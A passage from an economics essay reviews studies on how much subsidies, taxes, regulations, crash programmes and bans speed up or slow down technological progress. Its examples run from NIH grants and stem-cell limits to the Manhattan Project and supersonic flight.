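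Comparing grant winners with unsuccessful applicants leaves out the benefits to everyone else. *Nurturing America's Seed Fund*, a 2026 review of the US programme in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that for every patent from a firm with an Energy Department grant, spillovers lead other firms and inventors to produce three more.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) measured such benefits for medical research. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), expert committees score grant applications, and each institute funds them in order of score until its money runs out. Near the cut-off, success is largely luck, so a research area can get extra funding because several of its borderline applications happen to succeed. The researchers compared lucky areas with unlucky ones, and used the scientific papers that patents cite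 to link grants to later patents by drug and biotechnology firms.

Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more private patents, or about one for every two or three grants. This figure accounts for any private research that public money crowded out, because they also counted patents in related areas that didn't build directly on NIH work. Half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted. Money for one line of medical research therefore speeds up others as well, and cutting it would presumably slow them too.

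Military research budgets depend heavily on wars and politics, so they provide another source of near-accidental changes in public funding. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that when a government spends 10 per cent more on research in an industry or firm, private research spending there rises by 5 to 6 per cent. This is crowding in, the opposite of crowding out. The 2025 version uses data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on French firms. Productivity rose as well, so the money must have bought at least some extra research, and not only the higher pay for the same engineers that Goolsbee's work would lead one to expect. Private research also increased in the same industry in other countries.

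In the studies that use a cut-off, giving a grant and refusing one have equally large effects, because the same comparison measures both. If firms that narrowly win a grant produce 1.3 times as many patents as firms that narrowly miss one, then refusing a grant to a firm at the cut-off divides its patents by 1.3. Taking money away from a laboratory that has already hired people and begun experiments may be more disruptive, but these designs don't test that.

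### Which subsidies work soonest

Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams rated the main ways of promoting innovation in a table that Van Reenen (2022) later used in a presentation. They admit that the ratings are subjective.

| Policy | Quality of evidence | How conclusive it is | When the main effects come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credits for research | High | High | Short run |
| Skilled immigration | High | High | Short to medium run |
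| Direct research grants | Medium | Medium | Medium run |
| Trade and competition | High | Medium | Medium run |
| Large missions, such as a moon landing | Low | Low | Medium run |
| More university places in science and engineering | Medium | Medium | Long run |
| Lower taxes on income from patents | Medium | Medium | None; costs exceed benefits |

Tax credits work fast because companies can expand projects they already understand. Taking the studies together, Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams conclude that a 10 per cent fall in the after-tax price of research raises the amount of research by at least 10 per cent in the long run. But governments can't easily aim tax credits at the work with the largest spillovers, whereas they can direct grants to basic research in universities. Low taxes on patent income do little to encourage invention, because multinational companies can move their patents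 on paper to the country with the lowest rate.

Immigration and education avoid the wage problem because they increase the number of researchers, which holds down their pay. One study found that when immigrant graduates' share of a US state's population rose by one percentage point, patents per person rose by 9 to 18 per cent. When Italy let more students take science and engineering degrees, invention increased, but many graduates went into finance and other jobs that involve little research.

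### Paying for results

A grant pays for work whether or not it succeeds. In an advance purchase commitment, a government or charity promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if somebody develops it. The commitment specifies the price, the quantity and the standard the product must meet.

Suppose a vaccine would cost $100 million to develop and has a one in ten chance of working. A company would need to earn more than $1 billion from a success to make the attempt worthwhile. If the people who need the vaccine can pay only $400 million in total, no company will try. If a buyer promises another $700 million for a working vaccine, a success would earn $1.1 billion, which is enough. If every attempt fails, the buyer pays nothing.

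A purchase commitment only works if companies believe it. Once they have spent money on research, the buyer will be tempted to push the price down, so the commitment needs to be a binding contract. The buyer also has to describe the product in advance, which is easier for a vaccine than for an invention nobody has thought of. And a small firm may not be able to pay for years of work before the reward comes. The British tax relief and the American grants worked best for such firms, so purchase commitments are a poor replacement for either scheme.

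The best-known case is the $1.5 billion that five governments and the Gates Foundation committed in 2009 to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers had already nearly finished developing suitable vaccines, so the commitment mostly tested whether such a promise could get factories built, and much less whether it could make an invention arrive sooner. But research does seem to follow expected sales. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite a study of the drug industry by Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn in which a 1 per cent increase in market size raised research by around 4 per cent.

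### Why the whole economy moves less

Clancy warns in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that the results of one programme may not be typical of public research as a whole. The economists Atkeson and Burstein instead modelled the entire economy, and found that research subsidies of a reasonable size would raise productivity only modestly over 20 years.

Suppose productivity grows by 1 per cent a year, all of it because of research. If extra research is no more productive than the average, 10 per cent more research can raise growth to at most 1.1 per cent a year. At that rate, productivity after 20 years would be about 2 per cent higher than otherwise, which puts the economy about two years ahead. The assumption that extra research is no more productive than the average means that λ, the response of pace to effort in the research law, is no greater than 1.

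This ceiling is too low if productivity would fall without research, for example because old products disappear. If it would fall by 1 per cent a year, research contributes two percentage points, one to offset the decline and one to produce the growth we see, so 10 per cent more research could add up to 0.2 points a year. That would double the gain after 20 years to about 4 per cent. Atkeson and Burstein call this decline social depreciation, and found that it can be substantial in plausible models where research creates new kinds of product. It would increase the loss from cutting research by as much as it increases the gain from adding to it.

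The modest result also applies to general subsidies for firms' research, while a government could choose research with unusually large spillovers. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, classified every significant postwar change in the research budgets of five US federal agencies. They found that more money for non-defence research led to more innovation and, in the long run, higher business productivity. In the December 2025 version, they put the return at 140 to 210 per cent, well above the 60 per cent that Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams cite for companies' research. If they are right, the choice of research matters a great deal, but the gains still take a long time.

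### Does the technology arrive sooner?

More patents and more spending are only indirect evidence that a technology will arrive sooner. A company may use new money to patent things it already knew, or to make many small improvements while the main advance takes as long as before. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues checked for the first problem and found no fall in the quality of patents, but they didn't study the second. A grant may also change which firm makes an advance but bring it forward by only a few months, if a rival was close behind. Howell's finding on revenue is more direct evidence, since it suggests that the firms had something to sell, but it doesn't show when the same products would have appeared without the grants.

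Researchers rarely know when a technology would have arrived without public money, so they have to use assumptions to estimate how much the money changed its arrival date.

Suppose spending on a field rises by 10 per cent and stays there, and higher wages absorb four points of the increase, somewhat more than Goolsbee's figures imply. Research effort then rises by about 6 per cent. If λ is 0.75, the pace of progress rises by a factor of 1.06^0.75, or about 4.5 per cent. A goal that was ten years away would take 10 ÷ 1.045 years, arriving about five months early.

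| Change in spending | Pay | Research effort | Pace | Ten-year goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 10% | Unchanged | Up 10% | Up 7.4% | 8 months early |
| Up 10% | Absorbs four points | Up 6% | Up 4.5% | 5 months early |
| Up 10% | Absorbs everything | Unchanged | Unchanged | On time |
| Divided by 1.1 | Unchanged | Divided by 1.1 | Divided by 1.074 | 9 months late |

Five months may be an overestimate. If half of the ten years goes to trials or construction that more money can't speed up, the gain is about two and a half months. Public money is also only part of a field's spending. According to Azoulay and colleagues, the NIH paid for 28 per cent of US medical research in 2008, so it would have had to raise its budget by about 36 per cent to increase the total by 10 per cent on its own. A smaller increase would have been enough if private firms had responded by spending more, as they did with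 defence research.

The last row of the table reverses the first, and the difference between eight months and nine arises only because the effects are measured in months. There would be a real difference if pay rises easily but rarely falls. Extra money would then go partly into salaries, as in the second row, while a cut of the same size would reduce the amount of research without lowering salaries, as in the last. Withdrawing the money would therefore delay the goal by nine months, while adding it would gain only five.

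## How much do taxes, rules and funding limits slow innovation?

Taxes, rules and limits on funding usually reduce innovation in the places and fields they cover, sometimes by a third or more. Their effect on a technology's progress worldwide is much harder to measure, because when a country produces fewer patents or papers, the research may have stopped or it may have moved to another place or field. Scientists may also have switched to a substitute for whatever the government restricted, which slows one technology and speeds up another.

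Suppose a country does half the world's research in some field, and a new tax cuts its output by 10 per cent. If the missing laboratories closed, the world's output falls by 5 per cent. If they moved abroad and carried on as before, the world's output stays the same. Someone who studied only that country would find a 10 per cent fall in both cases.

### French firms that stay below 50 employees

A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Many firms stop growing just below this size. None of these duties concerns research, but *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, examines whether firms also invent less to avoid reaching 50 employees.

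The researchers used records of about 182,000 firms with between 10 and 100 employees. Bigger firms are generally more likely to patent, but the share that do drops sharply just below 50 employees and rises more slowly with size above 50. Firms near the 50-employee limit might differ from others for some unrelated reason, so the researchers also looked at exporters whose foreign markets suddenly grew. For example, a French firm that was already selling cars to China in 2000 benefited from a boom it did not cause. On average, a market 10 per cent larger led to about 1.1 per cent more patents, but firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less.

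Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduce innovation across France by 5.7 per cent, enough to lower economic growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent a year. This estimate is much less certain than the dip at 50 employees, because it extends what happens near the limit to the whole economy. The estimated loss of innovation also ranges from 2.9 to 9.2 per cent, depending on how strongly patents are assumed to respond to research spending. When the researchers instead allowed for statistical uncertainty in the size of the implied tax, the loss was about 1 per cent or less in a quarter of their simulations and more than 10 per cent in another quarter.

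The missing patents were minor ones. A small improvement that takes a firm from 49 employees to 51 may not be worth the extra duties, but a breakthrough that doubles its size probably is. Aghion and colleagues found that the rules shifted invention towards labour-saving machines, but they found no loss among the patents that later inventors cited most. The rules may therefore have had little effect on when France made its major advances.

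Other labour laws may even encourage invention. Aghion and colleagues cite two studies in which innovation rose after laws made dismissal harder, perhaps because employers could no longer use the threat of dismissal to take the rewards of their employees' ideas.

### Taxes and inventors who move

American states have changed their tax rates often and at different times, so researchers can compare them. In *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century*, Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues (2021) followed 1.74 million American inventors from 1940 to 2000. A state that cuts taxes may also be helping business in other ways, so they checked their results using only changes in federal tax. Federal changes affect states differently, partly because some states let people deduct federal tax from their state taxable income. The effects estimated this way were slightly larger than the original estimates.

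Their elasticities measure how much patents respond to the share of an extra dollar that the taxpayer keeps. If a state's personal tax rate, including federal tax, rises from 34 to 35 per cent, people keep 65 cents of an extra dollar instead of 66, a fall of 1.5 per cent. The elasticity for personal taxes is 0.8 to 1.8, so the state's patents would fall by 1.2 to 2.7 per cent. The elasticity for corporate taxes is higher, at 1.3 to 2.8. The average quality of patents hardly changes in either case.

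Higher personal taxes reduce a state's patents mostly by leading inventors to produce less, while higher corporate taxes do so almost entirely by moving invention to other states. The number of inventors from elsewhere who live in a state is about seven times as responsive to its corporate tax as the number of home-grown ones. When Akcigit and colleagues looked at federal taxes, which inventors can't avoid by moving to another state, the effect of personal taxes was about as large as at the state level, but the effect of corporate taxes was much smaller. A state's experience with corporate tax is therefore a poor guide to what a national tax would do. The national effect may in turn overstate the effect on invention worldwide, since inventors can also emigrate.

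These estimates leave out much of what the tax money buys. Inventors respond less to taxes in places where many others work in the same field, and public spending on universities and transport may help such clusters form. Taxes also had a weaker effect on individual inventors after 1970 than before.

### Stem-cell scientists find other money

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which come from early embryos and can develop into any kind of tissue. Scientists could use federal money only for work on cell lines that already existed, but they could still create new ones with private or state money.

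Whether this policy counts as a restriction depends on the baseline. It gave the field its first federal money, but scientists had expected better terms under the previous government, and many saw the conditions as a cut.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counted the later papers that cited 16 founding papers in stem-cell research, separating American authors from foreign ones. It did the same for RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that also began in the United States in 1998 but was not subject to the funding limits on stem-cell research. American stem-cell research was 35 to 40 per cent below the level expected if it had kept pace with foreign research as well as American work on RNA interference did. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003.

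It then recovered between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at elite universities reversed almost all of the decline, probably because they could find other funders. Papers written with foreign partners had been less affected. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that their method is very poor at detecting moves into entirely new fields, because it follows only work that cites the founding papers.

The loss is hard to see in the field's total output. In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) counted 1,847 papers on these cells published up to 2010. Researchers in the United States produced 34 per cent of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference and slightly more than their share of other stem-cell research. Vakili and colleagues conclude that the policy had no significant overall effect on American output. This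 can be reconciled with the earlier shortfall because the whole world published only 42 papers in the field's first five years. A large percentage loss at that stage amounted to few papers, and the rapid growth that followed would have hidden it.

State governments replaced some of the missing money, spending $250 million on the field in 2007 alone. From about that year, publications rose steeply in the first five states to fund the field and fell in the states that never did. Scientists also worked with colleagues abroad, and almost 30 per cent of the American papers had a foreign co-author. The policy did have some effect on the creation of new cell lines, which was its target. American scientists' output of this work fell by about 6 per cent relative to their other research on these cells, while countries with looser rules did more of it.

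Ten other countries, including Germany, Japan, France and Italy, had stricter policies, which typically banned research on embryonic cells. Over the same years they produced 11 per cent of the world's papers on embryonic stem cells, but 28 per cent of other stem-cell papers. Countries with permissive policies produced 54 per cent of the embryonic papers and 43 per cent of the others. Prohibition seems to have reduced research much more than withholding one source of money did, though countries that banned the work may also have had fewer scientists who wanted to do it. We can't tell from these figures how much of the lost research moved abroad, because when other countries published less, the permissive countries' share would have risen even if they had published nothing extra.

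### Rules about what companies can sell

Rules can also discourage research by making its results harder to sell. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, the US Congress required companies to show the FDA that a new drug worked. Before that, they had to show only that it was safe.

Peltzman (1973), an economist at the University of Chicago, concluded that the cost of complying had caused a marked fall in drug innovation. The blog Cafe Hayek (2020) puts his estimate at 60 per cent fewer new drugs over the following decade. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, and the law was meant to keep such drugs off the market, so Peltzman used experts' evaluations to weigh the money saved on bad drugs against the benefits lost on good ones. He estimated that the losses were much greater, and that the net harm was equivalent to a tax of between 5 and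 10 per cent on Americans' spending on drugs.

The FDA and others questioned whether the law had caused the decline. They argued that companies were running out of easy discoveries and would have produced fewer new drugs under any rules. But the number fell much more sharply in the United States than in the rest of the world, even though other countries were also becoming stricter. The law therefore probably caused some of the 60 per cent decline, though not necessarily all of it. Thalidomide had probably made companies and doctors more cautious anyway. Some drugs also went on sale in other countries first, which delayed them for American patients but didn't mean that companies had done less research.

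A more recent study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), has a similar weakness. It examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. The GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, took effect in May 2018. It requires app developers to ask users' permission before using their data to target advertisements, and to let users see and erase that data. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and launches of new ones fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the law reduces the use of apps and their value to consumers by about a third each.

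Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control condition and had left out a key variable, so it probably overestimated how many apps the law had removed. They think other changes in the Play Store may better explain the loss. The lack of a control also makes it unclear how much of the fall in launches the law caused. Launches are also a weak measure of innovation, since many new apps do little that older ones don't, and some of the apps that vanished may have depended on practices the law was meant to stop. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the research, notes that apps did become less intrusive.

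### A treaty that sped up research

Restricting one technology can accelerate another. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the use of CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) found that the treaty increased research on alternatives. An earlier draft compared possible substitutes for CFCs with molecules that had similar uses but were unrelated to ozone. It found that patents on the substitutes increased by 400 per cent relative to these molecules after the treaty, and scientific articles by 500 per cent.

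Dugoua argues that the treaty set off almost all the research on substitutes, contrary to the common explanation that it succeeded because companies already had them ready. Her counts may overstate the growth in useful research, because they include any patent or article that mentions a substitute, and people mention a chemical more often once it is in common use. But this is unlikely to explain all of such a large increase.

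The Montreal Protocol worked well for replacing a harmful chemical, but it would have been a poor way to slow refrigeration, because people still wanted cold food and manufacturers had a strong reason to find another way to provide it. Whether redirected research counts as a success therefore depends on what the government wanted to slow.

### Comparing small changes in both directions

Small changes in subsidies and restrictions have effects of roughly similar size. The table lists the estimates for taxes and rules alongside those for tax relief on research.

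| Lever | Change of one per cent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Research tax relief in Britain | Fall in the cost of research | 3.9% more patents |
| Research tax relief in most other studies | Fall in the cost of research | 1–2% more research |
| Personal taxes in US states | Fall in the share of income kept | 0.8–1.8% fewer patents |
| Corporate taxes in US states | Fall in the share of profit kept | 1.3–2.8% fewer patents, mostly because invention moves |
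| French rules at 50 employees | Fall in the share of profit kept | About 2.2% less innovation |

The highest figure is for a subsidy, but it comes from small British companies that were short of cash, so it doesn't show that encouragement is generally stronger than discouragement. The rows also measure different things, since making research one per cent cheaper is not the same as letting its owners keep one per cent more of the profit.

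The French and British results also agree partly by assumption. To calculate the French loss, Aghion and colleagues took their figure for how strongly patents respond to research spending from an earlier version of the British study of tax relief. They therefore assumed that French firms lose patents when discouraged from research at the same rate that British firms gain them when encouraged.

The best test would use a single policy that governments have moved in both directions, and state taxes are the obvious candidate. Akcigit and colleagues studied the largest tenth of tax rises and the largest tenth of tax cuts, comparing each state over four years with a weighted average of similar states that had made no large change. By the third or fourth year, states with a large rise had about 12 to 15 per cent fewer patents and inventors than the comparison states.

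But the researchers relabelled every cut as a rise before combining the two, so this result is an average of the damage from rises and the benefit from cuts. If rises had reduced patents by 20 per cent and cuts had increased them by only 7 per cent, the average would have been much the same. The main estimates also assume that rises and cuts have equal and opposite effects. Patents fall along a fairly straight line as taxes go from unusually low to unusually high for a given state and year, which slightly supports this assumption, because one might expect a bend if only rises mattered. The researchers have published their data, so somebody could estimate the two effects separately.

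The size of the average effect of personal taxes is also in doubt. Akcigit and colleagues convert the fall of 12 to 15 per cent into an elasticity of 1.8 to 2.3, which seems to match their other results. But they divide the fall by the percentage change in the tax rate, while their other elasticities use the percentage change in the share of income people keep. A typical large change of 2.25 percentage points is 6.6 per cent of a 34 per cent tax rate but only 3.4 per cent of the 66 per cent that people keep. Using the share kept, the elasticity would be about 3.5 to 4.4, roughly twice as high.

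There is less evidence on other policies that have been both tightened and relaxed. Spain relaxed a labour rule that, like the French one, applied only to firms above a certain size. Innovation rose, as expected, according to a study cited by Aghion and colleagues, but nobody has measured the Spanish gain and the French loss on the same scale. When the US government lifted its stem-cell limits in March 2009, states and foreign partners had already been filling the gap for years, and Vakili and colleagues' count stops in 2010.

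In the earlier example of a technology ten years away, 10 per cent more spending raised research effort by 6 per cent and brought the goal about five months closer. If pay falls as readily as it rises, a 10 per cent spending cut likewise lowers effort by 6 per cent. The pace of progress then falls to 0.94^0.75, or 95.5 per cent, of what it was, and the goal arrives nearly six months late.

Most of the studies cover one state or country, so the table also includes a country that does half the world's research on the technology. In some rows, half of the change in that country's research effort is offset abroad, because researchers leave when it cuts spending or come from other countries when it spends more.

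| Change in spending | World research effort | Ten-year goal |
|---|---|---|
| Up 10% everywhere | Up 6% | 5.1 months early |
| Down 10% everywhere | Down 6% | 5.7 months late |
| Up 10% in one country, no offset | Up 3% | 2.6 months early |
| Down 10% in one country, no offset | Down 3% | 2.8 months late |
| Up 10% in one country, half offset | Up 1.5% | 1.3 months early |
| Down 10% in one country, half offset | Down 1.5% | 1.4 months late |

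As before, the small gaps between gains and losses come only from the units. Restrictions slow technology less when researchers can move abroad, as people who doubt that technology can be slowed often point out. Subsidies also speed it up less when they attract scientists who would have done the same work elsewhere. Migration would make technology easier to speed up than to slow down only if researchers were more willing to leave a country that discourages them than to move to one that pays them. The American estimates can't show whether this is true, because they use one figure for both kinds of move.

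For changes of around 10 per cent, the studies give no good reason to think that speeding research up is easier or harder than slowing it down. They also can't rule out a substantial difference, because none of their designs would reliably have detected it if slowing research were half or twice as effective as speeding it up.

Looking only at small changes also leaves out outright bans, which have no equivalent for speeding up research. When a government forbids an activity, as several countries did with embryonic stem cells, everyone who obeys the law stops doing it. But a government can pay for every experiment that scientists propose and still not get the result it wants, because nobody yet knows how to produce it. However, a ban applies only where the government has authority, while a discovery made in one country can soon be useful everywhere.

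## What do crash programmes and halted technologies show?

Governments sometimes change the pace of a technology by far more than 10 per cent. The Manhattan Project may have halved the wait for the first atomic bomb, while bans and public disgust have kept human cloning at almost zero for three decades. These extreme cases suggest how far the pace can move in each direction, but they are few, and the best-known ones are unrepresentative.

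### Bombs, Moon rockets and vaccines

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and by 1941 British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible. So when President Roosevelt tentatively approved an American bomb in January 1942, the main problem was making the fuel, uranium-235 or plutonium. Nobody had produced more than specks of either. Some proposed methods needed parts that no factory had ever made, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's archive of research.

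The committee in charge compared four methods in May 1942 and couldn't tell which was best, so it recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible, as the Nuclear Museum recounts. On 28 December, less than four weeks after the first self-sustaining chain reaction, Roosevelt approved full-scale plants for three of them, according to OSTI. This was the kind of parallel research Scherer analysed, on a huge scale.

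The Manhattan Project cost about 15 times its original estimate of $148 million. The table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, which compares the atomic bomb and Moon landing programmes with American energy research after the 1973 oil crisis.

| Programme | Cost in 2008 dollars | Average per year | Peak share of GDP |
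|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1975–80 | $40 billion | $7 billion | 0.1% |

Any date for when the bomb would have arrived without the Manhattan Project is a guess. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, warns that nobody can change one variable in the past and know what would have followed. Other countries' programmes give a rough idea. Germany had a small wartime programme and never got a reactor to work. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from stolen American designs, and Britain tested one in 1952, with scientists who had worked on the American project. If the first bomb would otherwise have come in about 1952, the Manhattan Project roughly halved the time between the discovery of fission and the first bomb, from more than 13 years to less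 than seven.

President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead in January 1950, and the United States tested one in November 1952. Herbert York, a physicist and former director of a US weapons laboratory, thought that without Truman's order a full-scale test would probably have come in 1955 or 1956. By his estimate, the order again made the programme about twice as fast. But York thought the order was unnecessary, so he had some reason to assume that the delay without it would have been short.

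Even the Manhattan Project may have wasted time. The physicist Edward Teller blamed its leaders for dropping the centrifuge, one of the four methods of enriching uranium. In Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, he estimates that this mistake cost more than half a billion dollars and prolonged the war by about a year. According to the article, another six months of work would have solved the centrifuge's engineering problems. That seems optimistic, since practical centrifuges took until the 1950s. A bomb also had many other scientific, engineering and political requirements, which Ord (2022) lays out with examples of nations that failed to meet them.

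Apollo began with less of the groundwork done. When President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to fund a Moon landing, Americans had spent only 15 minutes in space, although engineers were already working on the rocket's main engine. NASA saved time by testing all three stages of the new rocket together on its first flight instead of one by one, and it put astronauts on the third flight. It landed two men on the Moon in July 1969. Haste may also have contributed to a fire during a ground test in 1967, which killed three astronauts and delayed crewed flights by well over a year.

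Drago thinks Apollo produced technologies that might not have existed for decades otherwise. This is plausible for the landing itself, since nobody has walked on the Moon since December 1972. The Soviet Union was trying too, but its Moon rocket failed on all four test flights. The same evidence makes Apollo a poor model for speeding up a technology that people already want to buy. Private companies would develop that kind of technology anyway, though more slowly, so a government programme gains less.

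Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for covid-19 vaccines, is closer to this situation. It started in May 2020 and spent more than $10 billion. Regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Here too, much of the science was already done. Researchers had worked out which part of a coronavirus to target, and two companies had spent about a decade on the mRNA technology behind the first two vaccines.

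Warp Speed backed six vaccines based on three technologies and paid factories to make doses during the trials, even though the doses might have to be thrown away. But Pfizer, whose vaccine was first, declined American money for development and took only an advance order worth almost $2 billion. Britain authorised that vaccine before the United States did. Without Warp Speed, the first vaccine might have arrived at about the same time, with fewer doses to follow. Comparing 11 months with four years therefore greatly overstates what the programme achieved.

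The trials were also quick because so many people were catching the virus. Pfizer's main trial had about 43,000 volunteers and reached its final result after 170 of them fell ill, which would have taken much longer with a rare disease. Researchers could have shortened this step further with challenge trials, which involve deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that not using them for covid cost between $1 trillion and $10 trillion and led to between 100,000 and a million deaths. It attributes the failure to use them to the incentives of ethics boards. The estimate is very rough, and earlier trial results would have helped less than it suggests unless factories had also produced doses earlier. Still, governments had an enormous incentive to hurry, and they left one of the slowest steps alone for ethical reasons.

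### What a crash programme needs

In the late 1970s, the US government spent as much per year on energy research as it had on Apollo, but the research didn't free the country from imported oil. The Congressional Research Service suggests two differences from the atomic bomb and Moon landing programmes. Those programmes each had a single goal, while energy had to be secure, cheap and clean, and these aims sometimes conflicted. The government was also the only customer for bombs and Moon rockets, but new fuels had to compete in the market. When oil prices fell in the 1980s, the case for synthetic fuels mostly disappeared, and the corporation Congress had created to promote them closed in 1986.

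The energy programme was smaller relative to the economy, so lack of money may be part of the explanation. But the successful programmes also began when scientists broadly knew what to build, and spent their money on turning that knowledge into a working product. A government trying to build an atomic bomb in 1930 would not have known what to fund.

Useful knowledge can also go unused for years until someone pays to develop it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but, as Grace points out, nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development supported the effort to mass-produce penicillin, along with work on radar and many other technologies. When an idea has been neglected, even a modest effort to develop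 it can make a large difference.

The wartime push also had effects long after the war. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used data on all the inventions the office funded and found that its spending created clusters of technology firms across the country, with more high-tech start-ups and jobs. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s. The likely reason is that researchers and firms are more productive near others in the same field, so one cluster attracts the next generation of inventors. Some of these inventors would presumably have worked elsewhere in the country, so the clusters' growth overstates the gain to American technology as a whole.

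### Technologies that people held back

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm it might do to others. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises the only three cases the group has investigated: nuclear power, challenge trials and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). It also lists genetically modified crops and human genetic engineering as plausible cases that the group hasn't studied. Grace's 2022 list is also a set of guesses about which technologies caution has slowed.

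Nuclear power has met resistance since the 1960s. Local protesters helped stop a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in 1964. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided in 2011 to close all its reactors. AI Impacts gives most weight to political decisions, local opposition that grew into national movements, and accidents that served as warnings. Most opponents were worried about safety.

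Money also mattered. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and construction costs were soaring. Safety rules were one reason for the rising costs, so these explanations overlap. France had the same technology and faced the same oil crisis, but it built enough reactors to supply most of its electricity. So politics made a large difference, though it affected how many reactors each country built more than how they were designed. AI Impacts estimates that countries gave up $1 billion to $10 billion a year in value, plus 1,000 to 10,000 lives. The money is tiny compared with the world economy, which supports Barnett and colleagues' point about coal and gas as substitutes.

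Europe has kept genetically modified crops out of most of its fields for a generation, even though they are profitable enough for farmers elsewhere to plant them on about 200 million hectares. European governments stopped approving new ones in 1998, after campaigns over safety and the environment, and didn't start again until 2004. Since 2015 each country in the European Union has been able to ban their cultivation, and most have done so. Shoppers didn't want them either, and supermarkets took them off the shelves. One type of maize is still grown, mainly in Spain, and European farmers feed their animals on imported modified soya. Much of the research went ahead on other continents. The German company BASF, for example, moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States in 2012.

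Human reproductive cloning comes closest to a worldwide halt. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of people, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby. The bans were partly meant to protect safety, since Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, but many people would object to cloning even if it were safe. Few people want to be cloned, and most infertile couples have better options, so weak demand probably explains the halt as much as the bans do.

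Heritable genome editing, which makes changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants inherit, has more potential customers. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Since 2015, the US Congress has stopped the FDA from considering any trial. Safety concerns are justified because editing can cause unintended changes and the child can't consent to the risk. Several American start-ups began to pursue the technology in 2025, so investors evidently expect a market.

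*Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) cites cloning and heritable editing as technologies that humanity has chosen not to pursue. Grace finds it notable that countries have held back from altering human reproduction without any explicit agreement, although doing so might make them more competitive. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to bring an advantage, and that it has been possible for only about one generation. Their point is fair, but it also means we can't infer from the case of cloning how governments would treat a technology that brings an advantage within a few years.

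Noise and cost, more than safety, held back supersonic passenger flight. Congress ended funding for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, banned civilian supersonic flight over land because sonic booms disturb people on the ground. The ban removed some of the most valuable routes. Airlines could still fly supersonic over the ocean, but only 14 Concordes entered service, all with the national airlines of Britain and France, which built them. Concorde burned far more fuel per passenger than ordinary aircraft, so it would probably have struggled even without the ban. A larger market might have paid for better successors, though.

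In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal its ban on civil supersonic flight over land and set noise limits instead. Governments rarely reverse a restriction after half a century, and this case shows why imposing a rule and repealing it may have unequal effects. The ban could stop flights at once, but after a repeal companies still have to develop an airliner, build it and find passengers who will pay to fly on it.

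### Machines that Britain couldn't keep at home

Some attempts at restraint failed completely. From the 1780s, Britain tried to keep its new textile machinery to itself by banning exports of the machines and the emigration of workers who understood them. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) found that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the ingenuity of the officials responsible. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exports in 1843. By then, smugglers had been taking machines and drawings abroad for decades. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, memorised the designs, left for America in 1789 and helped found its cotton industry.

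One reason for the failure was that the British state was weak. According to the blog post *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance. The post contrasts this with today, when many foreign firms comply with American export controls for fear of penalties. Barnett and colleagues describe a more recent failure from the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and promoted a chip that would have let it read private messages. The effort collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

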